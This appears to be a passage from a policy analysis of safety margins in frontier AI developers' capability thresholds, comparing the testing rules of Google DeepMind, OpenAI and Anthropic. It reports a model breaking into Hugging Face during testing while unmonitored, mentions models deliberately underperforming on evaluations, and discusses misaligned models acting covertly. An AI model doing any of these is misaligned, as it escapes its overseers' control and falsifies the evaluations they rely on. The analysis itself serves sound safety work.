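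| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Tests with suitable scaffolds and computation. An alert threshold below the danger level, with a safety buffer that the company can adjust. |
| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework that meets the Code's risk-management criteria, which the developer gives to the EU AI Office. |
| METR, March 2024 | A safety margin for later enhancements by the developer or by outsiders. Fine-tuning for instructions and basic agent work before testing. |

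Of the three companies, Google DeepMind comes closest to the condition s + g + f < T. Its alert thresholds are meant to show when a model may reach a danger level before the next full assessment. If progress makes the buffer between the alert thresholds and the danger levels too small, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. It also asks evaluators to consider the systems people are likely to build with the model. But the framework describes the thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the danger levels and doesn't give the size of the buffer. If later enhancements can add 1.21 logits, a marginal buffer would not be enough.

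Google DeepMind also makes an exception for AI research. It accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into other dangerous uses of a model than its own evaluators do, but it expects no other group to try harder than the company itself to use the model for AI research. It may therefore use its own progress as evidence. This makes g small for that ability, because the developer's researchers already try to get the most out of the model every day.

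OpenAI's framework has the most detailed instructions for testing. The company sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may be dangerous, but it doesn't specify how far below the danger level those scores should be. It promises to account for later improvements but gives no method. For models that deliberately underperform, it calls for a conservative upper estimate of what they could have scored, which serves as a safety margin.

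Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code relies on documents that the companies write. In May, OpenAI (2026) published one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. It has separate sections on analyzing a risk and on deciding whether to accept it. The California law fines large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Because a precise commitment is easier to violate than a vague one, the fines may discourage companies from committing to a number.

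### Anthropic's numerical rules and why it dropped them

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical threshold for its tests of autonomous ability. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. It could reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%, by succeeding 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others. The low pass mark acted as a margin. Someone with a 10% chance per attempt needs only 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. But a model that always solved 49% of the tasks and never solved the rest would have stayed below the threshold, although its average success rate would have been almost ten times that 5%.

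The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, measured in further scaling, between the current model and the danger level. Compute-equivalent gains offer a rough way to judge the size of that buffer. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting had a gain of about 9 in one family of models and typically about 1.4 in a newer family. A sixfold buffer could therefore be too small or more than enough, depending on which estimate applies.

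In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation with more general requirements. Evaluators had to match the effort they expected from attackers and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. The company said specific methods can become outdated and the science wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

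A review of the policy's first year supports that explanation. According to Anthropic (2026), the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so the company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests also left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers. The company had therefore set a size for the margin but could not dependably measure either the margin or the model's present ability. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

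The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed as well. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 version separated what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

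Dropping a poorly founded number was defensible, but outsiders could have checked whether a model was really a factor of 6 below a threshold. They will find it harder to judge whether an argument is strong, unless someone independent reviews it. The current policy requires an outside review only when a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research leaves out important information, or when the company's oversight trust requests one.

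### What the December 2025 assessment found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared all twelve companies' policies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under its standard, thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly, and developers may need new protections when scaffolds improve, even if the model stays the same.

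The policies scored between 8% and 34% overall, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%. It would have scored lowest, at 39%, on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This leaves no definite T to measure a margin from, so the size of the margin is almost impossible to judge. The study also describes revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

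These scores are based on written commitments, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse than its score suggests. They predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's April revision. Some details now appear in reports on individual models instead. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation and deliberate underperformance.

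### If no test can prove an upper limit

Developers have to decide whether to release models even though no one can try every prompt and scaffold. Even if this means no figure for g + f is safe, a margin based on measured gains is better than one that assumes the gains are zero.

A developer can also check whether its margins are the right size. At each release, it can write down the largest later gain it considers plausible, then retest the model a year later with the best new methods. If it gave a larger gain a 5% chance each time, but three models out of ten had one, its margins were too small. This check takes years and several models, and a few surprises could be bad luck. Still, it would give outsiders a record to examine, unlike a statement that the company has considered the uncertainty.

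### The cost of false alarms

A wide margin will also flag models that could never do the dangerous task. With a danger level of 50% and a limit of 23%, a developer would have to treat a model that scores 25% as possibly dangerous, although it might never score above 30%. Anthropic dropped fixed tests in 2024 partly for this reason, saying they could be too conservative and could also miss new risks.

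At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the best models would gain about 1.1 logits a year on a benchmark with a slope of 2. A margin of 0.36 logits would therefore trigger the alarm about four months before the best models' measured scores reached the danger level, and a margin of 1.21 logits about 13 months before. A year of unnecessary restrictions hurts the developer and users who wanted the model for something harmless.

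Developers will want a narrow safety margin if an alarm stops a release, but they can accept a wide one if it only starts a closer examination. OpenAI's framework combines quick automated tests with what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies and work by outside experts. Google DeepMind's process is similar, and the company may raise the alert threshold if the closer examination shows that a model is still far from the danger level.

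That last step avoids needless restrictions on a harmless model, but it also lets the people who want to release a model change the threshold after the model has crossed it. Misuse would be easier to notice if each change required new evidence and the old and new thresholds were published.

### Testing more often and monitoring use

Developers can also reduce f by retesting more often, so that each claim has to hold for less time. Anthropic tried this, but its first policy, which required new tests every three months, pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. One round finished three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation. The 2024 version of the policy extended the interval to six months.

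A shorter interval between tests lowers f but can raise g, because the tests may be rushed. Suppose again that new methods add 0.1 logits a month, and that a rushed test misses 0.5 logits while a thorough one misses 0.2. Rushed tests every three months then require a margin of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 logits, and thorough tests every six months require the same margin, 0.2 + 0.6. The frequent tests are better if new methods add more than 0.1 logits a month, and the thorough ones are better if they add less.

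A fixed schedule can also miss a sudden improvement. OpenAI's framework addresses this by having the company watch for new elicitation methods and reassess its evaluations as needed. Google DeepMind's triggers for a new full assessment are mostly changes to the model, such as a version with meaningful new abilities, although the company also monitors models after release.

Monitoring can replace part of the margin by catching dangerous use when the capability estimate is wrong, but only if it is running at the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. The same mistake therefore undermined both the capability estimate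 and the monitoring, which were supposed to be separate protections.

OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which takes roughly 20% extra computation. A developer that relies on monitoring to justify a narrower margin should switch it on before knowing whether a model needs it. Monitoring can't justify a narrower margin for released weights, because a developer can't monitor copies running on other people's computers.

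### Matching the effort to the attacker

Companies can also narrow an inability claim to particular attackers. OpenAI's tests are meant to approximate the high end of what its expected attackers could get out of a model. Anthropic distinguishes individuals and groups with basic technical training from teams with millions of dollars and expert support. The same score can leave enough margin for a claim about the first group but too little for a claim about the second.

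This makes the problem manageable, but evaluators can easily underestimate what a poor attacker can obtain. An amateur who can't spend months building a scaffold can download one that a company spent months building. Evaluators should therefore use the best methods the attacker could get, which may be much better than any the attacker could make.

Falling prices add to f even without new techniques, because an attacker with a fixed budget can afford longer runs and more attempts each year. A test that simulates an attacker with $1,000 to spend today should therefore allow for what $1,000 will buy at the end of the horizon.

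### When there is no margin left

Until recently, OpenAI relied mainly on inability arguments to support its releases. Its April 2025 framework says that the company had been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their own limitations. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A wider margin or a better forecast no longer helps for cybersecurity, because s has already passed T. The company has to rely on safeguards instead, and it is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

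Other inability claims are becoming harder to support even before a model clearly crosses a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below one of its thresholds for AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The company decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

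Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such a case. Its argument about misaligned models, which might act against their developers' wishes, begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. Other claims cover the models' motives and the measures that would limit the harm if they misbehaved. The report acknowledges as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. A narrow margin is easier to accept in this kind of argument, as long as the other claims don't depend on the same capability estimate.
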